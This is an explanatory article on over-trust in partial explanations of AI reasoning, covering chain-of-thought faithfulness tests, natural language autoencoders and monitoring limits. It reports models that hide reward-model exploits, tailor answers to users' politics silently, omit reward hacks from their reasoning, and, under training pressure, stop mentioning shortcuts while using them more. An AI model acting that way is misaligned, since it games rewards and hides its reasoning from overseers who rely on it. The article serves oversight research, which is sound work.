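# Over-trust in partial explanations of AI model reasoning, and how to reduce it

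## What is a partial explanation, and when does trust in it become over-trust?

A partial explanation of an AI model's reasoning leaves out some of what the model's answer depended on. Even if every statement in it is true, a reader, whether a person or another AI model, can mistake it for a complete explanation. Trust becomes over-trust when the reader has more confidence than the explanation supports.

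A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In between, it works on long lists of numbers called activations, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. The model keeps one list for each position in the text and updates it through a stack of layers. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the list at the first layer encodes little more than the token at that position, while the list at the last layer converts directly into scores for the next token. The model works out its answer in the layers between, using numbers that mean nothing to a human reader.

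Readers therefore rely on text that stands in for the computation. Most often this is a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Some companies release only a summary of that text. Researchers can also translate activations into words. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses one model to turn an activation into text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say later. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) orders what an overseer might see by its distance from the computation: activations, the raw trace, a processed trace, and the explanation in the user's interface. Each step away from the activations can lose information or add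 distortions.

### How to describe the quality of an explanation

The two most useful terms, soundness and completeness, come from formal logic. A system is sound if everything it can prove is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) applies these terms to explanations of software, describing soundness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth". For an explanation of a single answer, soundness is the share of the explanation's statements that are true of the model's reasoning, and completeness is the share of what the answer depended on that the explanation includes.

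Papers use the term "completeness" differently. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research on explanation, uses it to mean that an explanation identifies all the underlying causes. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a framework for assessing explanation methods, relates it to how well an explanation generalises across the model. Some papers use the term "coverage" instead.

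Soundness is a share of the statements in the explanation, while completeness is a share of everything the answer depended on, most of which the explanation may leave out. Much of the difficulty comes from this difference. A reader who has only the explanation can question each statement in it but can't tell how much is missing.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an account that is entirely sound but far from complete. The Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...) are a sequence that turns up in counting problems. Suppose a program computes each number from the earlier ones and writes it down. Just before it computes 42, its record is 1, 1, 2, 5, 14. Every entry is correct and the program needs all of them, but the record doesn't show how it uses them. The program multiplies pairs of earlier numbers and adds up the products (1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1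 + 14×1 = 42). Someone who studies the record might well conclude that, from the second number on, the program triples the last number and subtracts one. That rule fits 2, 5 and 14, but it predicts that the next number is 41 instead of 42.

Faithfulness is the broader term. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses it for the alignment between an explanation and the model's true reasoning process, so an explanation can fall short by containing falsehoods or by leaving things out. Researchers often measure faithfulness with a test that doesn't distinguish the two. They add a hint to the prompt, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If the model switches to A and its chain of thought never mentions the professor, they mark the chain unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava object that omitting the hint makes the chain incomplete but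 doesn't by itself show that the rest of it misrepresents the model. Li and colleagues apply the word to single steps. They call a step faithful if the activations encode its content and that encoding helps to cause the output, so a chain could consist entirely of faithful steps and still omit the most important one.

Levy and colleagues call an explanation plausible if it convinces human readers and lays out a valid path to the answer, whether or not the model took that path. Legibility is a weaker property, the degree to which a reader can make sense of the text at all. Legible text can mislead even when the model uses it reliably. Levy and colleagues imagine a second Catalan program that adds ten to every number it writes and subtracts ten whenever it reads one back. Its record runs 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and a reader who didn't know about the added ten could read these numbers without knowing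 what they stand for.

### Omission, falsehood and concealment

Some omission is unavoidable. A model's computation is spread across many numbers at once, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of words, so Zaman and Srivastava describe the step from one to the other as lossy compression. Leaving out part of the process is an honest omission if what the explanation does include is true.

An explanation can also contain false statements, even without any intent to deceive. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic paper that introduced NLAs, reports an explanation that named a particular Korean chronicle as part of the text the model was reading. The text was about Korean historical records but did not mention that chronicle. Researchers call such an invented detail a confabulation.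 It lowers the explanation's soundness but may not affect its completeness.

Deliberate concealment can produce the same text as honest omission. To test auditing methods, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this from users. The researchers knew why the model's replies left out its motive because they had trained it to do so, but usually nobody knows. In another of their cases, an early audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool that testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although it had been told to report results accurately. NLA explanations referred to deception only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers took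 this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. That reading seems reasonable, but it relies on the model's internals, and a user who saw only the reply could not have told an oversight from a cover-up.

### Over-trust as a gap

Trust in a partial explanation is not a mistake in itself. It becomes one when confidence runs ahead of what a test would bear out, and the size of the mistake is the difference between the two:

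over-trust = claimed confidence − tested performance

Readers can be overconfident about how well they understand a model. An experimenter can test their understanding by changing something in the input, asking them what the model will now answer, and comparing their prediction with the model's actual answer. An explanation that lets readers predict the model in this way is called simulatable. Zaman and Srivastava treat simulatability as a practical standard for sufficient detail, but they add that an explanation can meet it and still omit a hint that swayed the answer. Accurate predictions therefore show that a reader has a useful understanding of the model, but not that the explanation was complete.

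Readers can also overrate the answer itself. The test is to compare how sure a reader is that the answer is correct with how often answers of that kind are correct. Levy and colleagues warn that text that looks like careful deliberation can raise trust without justifying it.

Two experiments by Li and colleagues show that partial explanations and over-trust can occur separately. In one, a jury of three OpenAI models judged other models' analyses of security flaws in computer code. The jurors had the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. They unanimously accepted an argument that null characters embedded in a string would make a program write past the end of its memory, which human reviewers rejected as technically wrong. Across the three models under test, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Missing information can hardly explain this, so overrating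 an answer does not require an incomplete account. In the other experiment, a monitoring model had to identify answers that a false appeal to authority had swayed. It was right in all 22 cases, although seven attempts to find a compact mechanism for the behaviour inside the monitored model all failed. A rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the monitor did not need the reasoning.

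People seem to overrate their understanding when an explanation is accurate but incomplete. Kulesza and colleagues built a music recommender, gave each of 17 people one of four versions of a paper explanation, and scored how well each person understood the system. One version described the real song-picking algorithm accurately but showed only 5 of the 15 similar listeners used to choose artists, and gave no overview of the whole process. Its readers had some of the worst scores, yet they trusted their explanation more than people given a complete but heavily simplified version trusted theirs. Participants also barely distinguished accuracy from completeness, rating the two an average of 1.5 points apart on a 21-point scale. These results are only suggestive because each version had about four readers. People given the more accurate explanations also voiced more questions and uncertainty,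 so they did not accept them passively.

Besides overlooking gaps in an explanation, readers fill them with their own assumptions. Every participant in that study assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they had a full list of its inputs in front of them. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general risk, in which users draw incorrect conclusions that the explanation never conveyed.

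### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a bank asks a model whether to lend money to a bakery, and the model answers no. The answer depended on ten facts. The model's explanation gives four of them accurately and in plain words: sales are falling, the rent is high, the owner already has a loan, and the business is young. Three more appear only as broken words and stray symbols that nobody at the bank can interpret, and the other three are missing.

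A loan officer reads the account and claims to understand 90% of how the model reached its answer. A colleague then prepares ten altered applications, each with one of the ten facts changed, and the officer predicts the model's answer to each. The officer correctly predicts that changing each of the four stated facts will flip the answer to yes. The officer doesn't know about the other six facts and predicts that the answer will stay no when they are changed. That prediction is right for only one of the six, a fact with too little weight to change the decision alone.

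| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness of the readable part | 4 of 4 statements true | 100% |
| Completeness | 4 of 10 facts stated | 40% |
| Claimed understanding | officer's own estimate | 90% |
| Tested understanding | 5 of 10 predictions right | 50% |
| Overrated understanding | 90% − 50% | 40 percentage points |

The three garbled facts count as missing because the officer learns nothing from them. For a reader who could decode them, the account would be 70% complete. If someone deleted the fragments to tidy the page, the account would still be 40% complete for the officer, but the last visible sign that something was missing would be gone.

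Ten predictions are enough to refute the officer's claim, because someone who could predict nine cases in ten would score five or fewer only about once in 600 such tests. The size of the gap is much less certain. The score also needs a baseline. The model can only answer yes or no, so a coin toss would get five right on average.

None of this shows whether the bakery should have had the loan. Suppose the officer is 95% sure that the refusal was right, but the bank's records show that only 80% of the model's refusals are right. The officer is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Learning the other six facts might not fix this, because an officer who could predict the model's decisions perfectly could still overestimate how often they are right.

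### Where omission enters

Facts can drop out at four places between the computation and the reader.

- The model never writes them down. Levy and colleagues compare a model to a person solving a problem at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word each time. Such a person may do several sums mentally and write only the result. The unwritten part may be growing: Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.
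- A summary drops them. Li and colleagues point out that a company's summary of a trace may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, which an overseer would need in order to judge how confident the reasoning was. They did not test any summaries, so this is an argument about what can happen and not a measurement.
- The researcher reads the wrong layer or position. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that each of Anthropic's NLAs reads a single layer and leaves the others untouched. The choice matters. In the audit of the model with the hidden motive, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to the scoring system with an NLA just before the model's midpoint, and none with NLAs two-thirds of the way through. Position matters too. They sampled 50 tokens from each response in a test that tempted Claude to commit blackmail,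 and their NLA detected awareness of being tested less often than the model had openly written about it.
- The explanation has no words for them. The basic J-lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token, and in roughly the first third of the model its output is mostly uninterpretable, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. NLAs write whole sentences, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that some information may be "unverbalizable" even so. Their example is a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger for unusual behaviour, which may be unable to put the trigger into words although other methods can detect it in the activations. They do not know how much this limits NLAs in practice.

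## How much does a written chain of thought leave out?

Nobody can list everything that a model's answer depended on, so researchers can't directly measure how complete a chain of thought is. Instead, they add an influence of their own and check whether it appears in the chain.

### The hint experiment

The usual version has four steps.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say C.
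2. Pick another option at random, say A, and ask again with a cue that points to A. Zaman and Srivastava used a sentence about a Stanford professor's opinion, a line of metadata containing the answer, and a black square that marked the right option in earlier examples and option A in the question itself.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to A.
4. Check whether the new chain mentions the cue. Another model usually does the reading.

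This procedure measures how often a chain of thought omits one planted influence that changed the answer. It reveals little about what else the answer depended on. Step 3 also excludes most of the data. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer in 67–76% of cases, and that many failed to mention the cue in those cases too. These omissions are harder to interpret, because leaving out a cue that had no effect doesn't make a chain of thought less complete.

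In a 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues put the correct option in the same position every time. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the chains of thought never mentioned the ordering. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a chain before they answer. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

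Those models are now well out of date, and an exam question with a stray hint isn't much like the work AI agents do. Agents read emails, notes and browsing histories, which can reveal what a user wants to hear. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models in this kind of situation in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The clue to the user's politics is either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool returns. The clue either states the preference outright or leaves the model to infer it from raw material such as a Slack conversation.

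To pass, the chain of thought had to state the decision to tailor the answer. Mentioning the user's politics was not enough, since a model can note them once and then argue for them throughout. All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when the same words appeared in the user's message, with gaps from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. In a separate test of 11 models, each identified the preferred side more than 80% of the time, which shows that they could read the cues.

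For an overseer, the important number is how often an answer follows the preference silently:

silent tailoring = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose chain states the decision)

If a model follows the cue in half of all answers and states that decision in 40% of the chains of thought behind them, then it follows the cue without saying so in 30% of all answers. Every model did this more often with tool cues than with user cues. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that gap by at most 7 points.

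The absolute rates depend on which model judges the chains. The published figures come from Claude Haiku 4.5. A second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, found more stated decisions on every model but reproduced the main pattern. The omission count may also include coincidental matches, since each question has two sides and answers matched the cue only 43% to 58% of the time in each condition. The researchers kept only questions on which the model took no firm stance without a cue, but some of the remaining answers may still have matched the user's side by chance, in which case there was no influence to report.

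### Unfaithful, or only incomplete?

Barez and colleagues treat such omissions as failures of explanation. They want the answer to depend on the steps in the chain, and the chain to disclose every critical cause of the answer. A chain need not spell out every internal computation, but a hint that changed the answer is clearly a critical cause. They also require soundness, by which they mean that the reasoning is correct by the standards of its subject, not that the chain reports it accurately.

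In one case, a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4, and it wrote a derivation that ended in 4. Analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value led to 4. The written chain omitted the hint and misstated where the 0.8 came from.

Barez and colleagues worry that other researchers rely on written chains of thought as accounts of a model's computation. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, and it identified 217 that did this. The paper's first version, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), reported 244.

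Zaman and Srivastava replied to that first version. They accept that chains leave hints out. Across three small models and three sets of reasoning questions, when a model switched its answer, at least 80% of the chains didn't mention the hint, and nearly all omitted it when the hint was metadata or black squares. They ask whether chains that omit the hint are otherwise worthless.

One test replaces the whole chain with three dots. If the answer changes, the model was using the chain. In many settings more than 20% of the failing chains passed this test, and for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares the figure reached 60%. Another test trains the model to forget a single written step and then asks for the answer with no chain. A changed answer suggests the step reflected something the model relied on. At least half of Llama-3.2-3B's eligible chains contained such a step. Gemma-3-4b did better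 on the first test and worse on the second, so a chain's score depends a good deal on the test used.

They also asked whether the hint acts through the chain or around it. To find out, they mixed prompts and chains. The direct effect is the change in the probability of the hinted answer when the hint enters the prompt but the old chain stays. The indirect effect is the change when the prompt stays plain but the chain comes from the hinted run:

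direct effect = p(hinted prompt, plain chain) − p(plain prompt, plain chain)

indirect effect = p(plain prompt, hinted chain) − p(plain prompt, plain chain)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with a plain prompt and a plain chain. Adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the plain chain raises it to 30%, and swapping in the hinted chain while keeping the plain prompt raises it to 45%. The direct effect, through the prompt, is 20 points, and the indirect effect, through the chain, is 35. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains never mentioned the professor. These chains therefore helped determine the answer rather than only justifying one the model had already settled on.

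The most relevant test for omission is repetition. Zaman and Srivastava drew 128 samples per question, kept those that switched to the hinted answer, and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. If n samples switched and c of them mention it, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4b reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black squares, extra attempts barely helped. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, since a model that never had the hint in its reasoning wouldn't mention it however often they asked.

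Some of that rise comes from making more attempts. If each chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be about 0.9, yet a user who read one chain would still miss the hint 87% of the time. The difference between hints is better evidence. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that models treat a person's recommendation, but not a metadata field, as worth acknowledging.

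The judge was also weak. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it caught only 31% of the real ones. The results of the dots and forgetting tests held up when restricted to chains that contained none of the hint's words, but the repetition test still depends on the judge.

In the latest version of their paper, Barez and colleagues reply that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness, but that any notable amount of it is dangerous. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues now describe chains that omit a hidden shortcut as lossy rather than false, and as useful once someone has validated them. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains are faithful. The two sides still differ on how far to rely on the steps a chain does contain.

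The label matters less for over-trust, because either way the reader isn't told what decided the answer. If anything, the indirect effect is worse for the reader, because the hint shapes the written steps, which then look like independent support for an answer that came from the hint.

### When an incomplete chain is enough

An overseer who only wants to catch one kind of behaviour may not need a complete account of the model's reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes this case in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad, and a model that needs the scratchpad to carry out a plan or a calculation has to leave some trace of that work there.

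METR collected maths problems that had whole-number answers and that a model had failed ten times out of ten, then gave the model a clue to each. If the model now answered correctly, it had almost certainly used the clue. The clues METR copied from Anthropic's earlier tests made the answer obvious, so it wrote 131 of its own, ranging from simple to complex. One was a fake record of a software change, which gave the answer as the length of a line of placeholder text plus 4,002. For each clue, METR also estimated how confidently the model could work out the answer without writing anything.

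Models that needed to write out their reasoning to use the clue almost always left evidence of using it. In 21,272 such runs, METR found only three in which the chain plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of decoding it. This standard is lenient, since a chain that attributed the numbers to a dream would pass if it showed the calculation. Models were unreliable even on complex clues under the stricter standard of Anthropic's tests, which requires the chain to acknowledge the clue.

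METR then gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the model that wrote the chain had really solved the problem. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It still caught about 99% when models could decode the clue without writing anything down. Presumably a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when the written reasoning doesn't lead to it.

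The detector's flags would be less reliable if clue use were rare. If 100 runs in 10,000 used a clue, these figures imply that the detector would catch 99 of them but also wrongly flag about 376 other runs, so only about one flag in five would be right.

The experiment also favoured the detector, which knew what kind of behaviour to look for. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. Gema and colleagues studied how models lean towards a user's politics, which a model can do without calculating anything. Access to the chain of thought measurably helped GPT-5.6-Luna detect this leaning only when the cue was in the user's message. METR's reassuring result therefore applies only to reasoning that a model can't do without writing it out.

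### Scores for legibility and coverage

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses no planted cues. A rater gives each chain of thought two independent scores, one for legibility and one for coverage. Legibility is how well the person who wrote the prompt could follow the reasoning, starting with whether it is in the same language as the prompt. Coverage is whether the chain contains all the reasoning the model needed to produce its final output. A chain in the wrong language can score zero for legibility and still earn full marks for coverage. A chain that says the model guessed on a multiple-choice question can also earn full marks for coverage.

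Keeping the two scores separate makes sense, because translation might make a chain in a foreign language readable but can't restore a missing step. But a chain can score high on both and still mislead, since neither score measures whether the reasoning is good or whether it agrees with the final answer. A rater who has only the text can judge whether the written steps would be enough to reach the answer, but can't check whether the model got there that way.

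In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. A chain that uses Pythagoras's theorem to get 13 cm for the third side, then adds the sides to get 30 cm, deserves full marks for legibility and coverage. It would deserve the same marks if the model had recalled the well-known 5-12-13 triangle without using the derivation. High coverage means the written argument has no missing steps, which is not enough to show that the chain is a complete account of the model's reasoning.

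### From the computation to the user

The omissions discussed so far all arise between the model's computation and the raw chain of thought. Most users see only something derived from the raw chain, and the four tiers that Li and colleagues distinguish show what else can be lost.

| Tier | What an overseer sees | What the step from the previous tier can change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal computation | Activations and the causal paths through them | – |
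| 2. Raw trace | The text the model writes before its answer | Drops influences and calculations that the model never wrote down |
| 3. Processed trace | A summary or filtered version of that text | Drops hedging, backtracking and self-correction; can add unsupported claims or make the reasoning look more coherent |
| 4. User-facing explanation | The final text in a report or interface | Can favour clarity, company policy or persuasion over fidelity |

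Suppose the raw trace for the bakery's loan application includes four of the ten facts and a note that the rent figure may be out of date. The summary reads "Falling sales, high rent and an existing loan make repayment doubtful", and the bank's website tells the baker that the application did not meet its affordability criteria. Completeness falls from 40% in the trace to 30% in the summary and zero in the website's message, even though every sentence in them could be true. The summary also leaves out the doubt about the rent, so it seems more certain than the trace.

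Experiments cover these steps unevenly. Li and colleagues tested only the first two tiers and had trouble establishing the link even there. Their probes could detect from a model's activations whether its analysis of code contained certain steps, such as identifying a security flaw. But classifiers given only the text did about as well, so the probes may have been picking up the words the model had just reread. When Li and colleagues removed the direction that one probe had found in the activations, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This difference is suggestive but falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

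The lack of evidence on summaries is a practical problem for researchers who run hint experiments on models whose developers release only summaries. If a summary doesn't mention the hint, the model may have left it out of the chain of thought, or the summariser may have cut it. Li and colleagues propose that researchers state which tier they examined and mark each link in their argument as supported, unsupported or assumed.

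### When training puts pressure on what a model writes

Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes in its chain of thought. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Anthropic researchers trained models in settings where they could get a high score by using an exploit instead of doing the intended work. The models learned the exploits, but in most of these settings they almost never mentioned them.

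Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), has since described a case in which training itself seems to have reduced mentions of shortcuts. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, Google put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The frequency of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61% during training. Someone who monitored only the chains of thought might have concluded that the model was giving up shortcuts.

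But the shortcuts had not become rarer. Signs of them in the model's solutions, which don't depend on what it wrote in its reasoning, rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Use of the shortcut vocabulary fell much more steeply than the number of mentioned shortcuts, perhaps because the chains that still mentioned a shortcut used fewer words to describe it.

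If training discourages talk of shortcuts, a model can either stop taking them or stop writing about them, and the second won't lower its score if shortcuts still score well. In a comparable run where Google hid the chain of thought from the training process, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions in the other run. This compares only two small runs, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. Still, it shows that we can't treat a drop in mentions as a drop in shortcuts without also checking the solutions.

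## How much does a translation of a model's activations leave out?

A model that has learned not to write about its shortcuts may still represent them in its activations, so translating those activations into words could recover some of what its chain of thought omits. But the translation can be just as partial as the chain of thought. It covers one activation at a time, while a long response produces thousands at every layer, and it describes only some of what that activation contains.

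### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA starts as two copies of the model under study, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained to pass an activation from one to the other through English text.

1. The verbalizer receives a prompt that asks it to describe a list of numbers. The activation takes the place of one token in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets, fewer than 500 tokens in all.
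2. The reconstructor receives only those snippets. It is a copy of the model cut off at the layer the activation came from, and it turns the text back into a list of numbers.
3. The training procedure compares the rebuilt list with the original. A smaller difference counts as a better explanation.

Unmodified copies of the model can't do this. A model normally never receives one of its own mid-layer activations in place of a word, so the verbalizer wrote nonsense at first. The researchers therefore gave both copies a warm start. They cut ordinary texts off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each text up to the cut. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

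For these summaries, Opus was instructed to list the four or five features that a language model would find most important for predicting what came next. Opus had only the text to go on, so it was guessing what another model would be "thinking". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this builds unknown biases into the explanations, and they didn't study those biases closely. The style of the summaries certainly survives the rest of the training. Their choice of subject matter may survive too, which would make the explanations less likely to mention anything that Opus tended to leave out.

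The last stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes explanations, the reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each, and training makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations that lead to a small reconstruction error. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to match the original activations. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. Only the warm start and the penalty keep the text readable, and the procedure doesn't directly reward explanations for being true or complete.

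### What the reconstruction score measures

Researchers report the quality of the round trip as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error / total variance)

The reconstruction error is the average squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The total variance is the average squared distance between the original activations and their mean, which is the error of a reconstructor that always returns the mean, whatever the text. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that, and an FVE of 1 means it is a perfect copy. The warm start alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

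A value of 0.8 does not mean that the explanation contains 80% of what the model was thinking, as a toy example shows. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is 2 if the text is about a loan and −2 if it is about a recipe. The second is 1 if the model is about to answer yes and −1 if it is about to answer no. If all four combinations are equally common, the mean is (0, 0), and every activation lies at a squared distance of 2² + 1² = 5 from it.

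Now suppose the verbalizer always states the topic and never the decision. The reconstructor gets the first number right. It has no information about the second, so its best guess is 0, which gives a squared error of 1 every time:

FVE = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8

This explanation includes one of the two facts, so it is 50% complete. The missing fact is the model's decision. An explanation that included only the decision would also be 50% complete, but its FVE would be 0.2.

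The score weights a fact by how much it changes the activation, which may have little to do with how much it matters to the answer. In an experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each concept into the part that the J-lens can read and the remainder. The readable part typically held 6–7% of the variance. Swapping that part for the corresponding part of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. A translation could therefore reproduce most of such a representation and still lose the part that mattered most to the model's answer.

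FVE is also an average over a large collection of ordinary text. If a model represents something only rarely, which may be true of a plan to deceive its users, an NLA can omit it every time and its score will barely drop.

The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than those for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests of whether explanations contained information that researchers expected the activations to hold. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that the models differ too much for a clean comparison. They also tracked how often one NLA's explanations of the model with the hidden motive referred to the scoring system. These references became more common over training, with an unexplained spike around the midpoint. The researchers suggest that an NLA's recall of any single concept may not improve steadily, even while its reconstructions do.

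Much of a translation's reconstruction score may come from describing what the model has just read. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites Anurin's study of publicly released NLAs, which attributed much of their reconstruction quality to "common-sense summaries of the preceding prompt". Such a summary can be accurate and useful, but anyone with the prompt could have written it.

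### What a sample of activations misses

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it translates, so a 10,000-token transcript would need about five million tokens of explanation for a single layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical to read in full, and in practice researchers read a sample.

To look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test, Anthropic took 50 random tokens from each response and had another model grade the NLA's explanation for each token. One explanation that referred to being tested was enough to flag the response. Anthropic reports flagging 16% of responses in a test for destructive actions during coding, although Claude never wrote down any such suspicion there. The method also flagged 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In those tests, the NLA seems to have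 recovered something the written reasoning left out.

In the blackmail test, the NLA found less suspicion than the model had openly written, partly because the tokens were sampled at random. Suppose a response is 5,000 tokens long and the suspicion takes up 50 of them. Each random token has a 1% chance of landing in that passage, so a sample of 50 would miss it entirely about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). Reducing that risk to 5% would take about 300 tokens.

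A larger sample might not have helped, however. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked tokens right beside the written statement and found no awareness in those explanations either. They leave the reason to future work. Because the translations missed a suspicion that the model had stated in its own words, a topic's absence from them doesn't show that the model wasn't representing it. The researchers also recommend using their percentages only to compare one test or condition with another. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time, and the rule of one flag in 50 tokens is arbitrary.

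The choice of layer can determine whether an explanation includes the model's motive. In the model with the hidden motive, the later-layer NLA that missed the scoring system still often mentioned individual biases that the model had learned to exploit. An auditor with only that NLA would have a possibly accurate list of odd habits, but not the motive that connected them. The researchers knew to look just before the midpoint because earlier work on the same model had located the relevant representation there. Nobody has that guidance for a new model, and the researchers trained the NLAs for their main tests at the later layer, two-thirds of the way through.

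### Why text can identify an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that even when a researcher picks the right token and layer, the explanation can omit the part a reader most wants, because the reconstructor can rebuild the activation without it. They imagine an NLA explanation with two clauses: that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first clause identifies the activation, and the second characterises what it does. If the first clause is enough to rebuild the activation, deleting the second doesn't make the reconstruction any worse.

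Their other example uses an earlier finding about Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activates a representation of Texas before answering "Austin". An explanation could describe that representation as "the state where Dallas is" or as "the Lone Star State". Both phrases pick out Texas, and they would score equally if the reconstructor recovered only what they have in common. But only the first suggests to the reader that Texas entered the reasoning through Dallas.

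This is an idealised argument, and Šekrst and Geld ran no experiments. The strongest evidence against it comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who changed "reward" to "penalty" in some explanations, rebuilt the activations, and found that the change altered the model's answers. The descriptive words therefore carried information about something that affected the answers. Šekrst and Geld reply that this connects the activation to the answer but doesn't establish what the activation is. It could be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions, or a leaning towards certain outputs. That seems right, but a reader still learns that information about rewards influenced the answer, not just which activation did.

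Denamganaï took the question further with a proof and two experiments. The proof shows that a reconstruction score can't tell whether an explanation means what it seems to mean. Take a working NLA and swap two words in everything the verbalizer writes, so that "sales" becomes "rent" and "rent" becomes "sales". Then make the reconstructor swap them back before it reads the text. If V is the verbalizer, R the reconstructor, s the swap and h the activation, then

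R(s⁻¹(s(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The two swaps cancel out, so the rebuilt activation and the FVE don't change. But a loan officer who reads the text will think that the bakery's rent is falling and its sales are high. The score depends only on whether the two halves of the NLA use words consistently with each other, so even a perfect score couldn't guarantee that a person would understand the explanation correctly.

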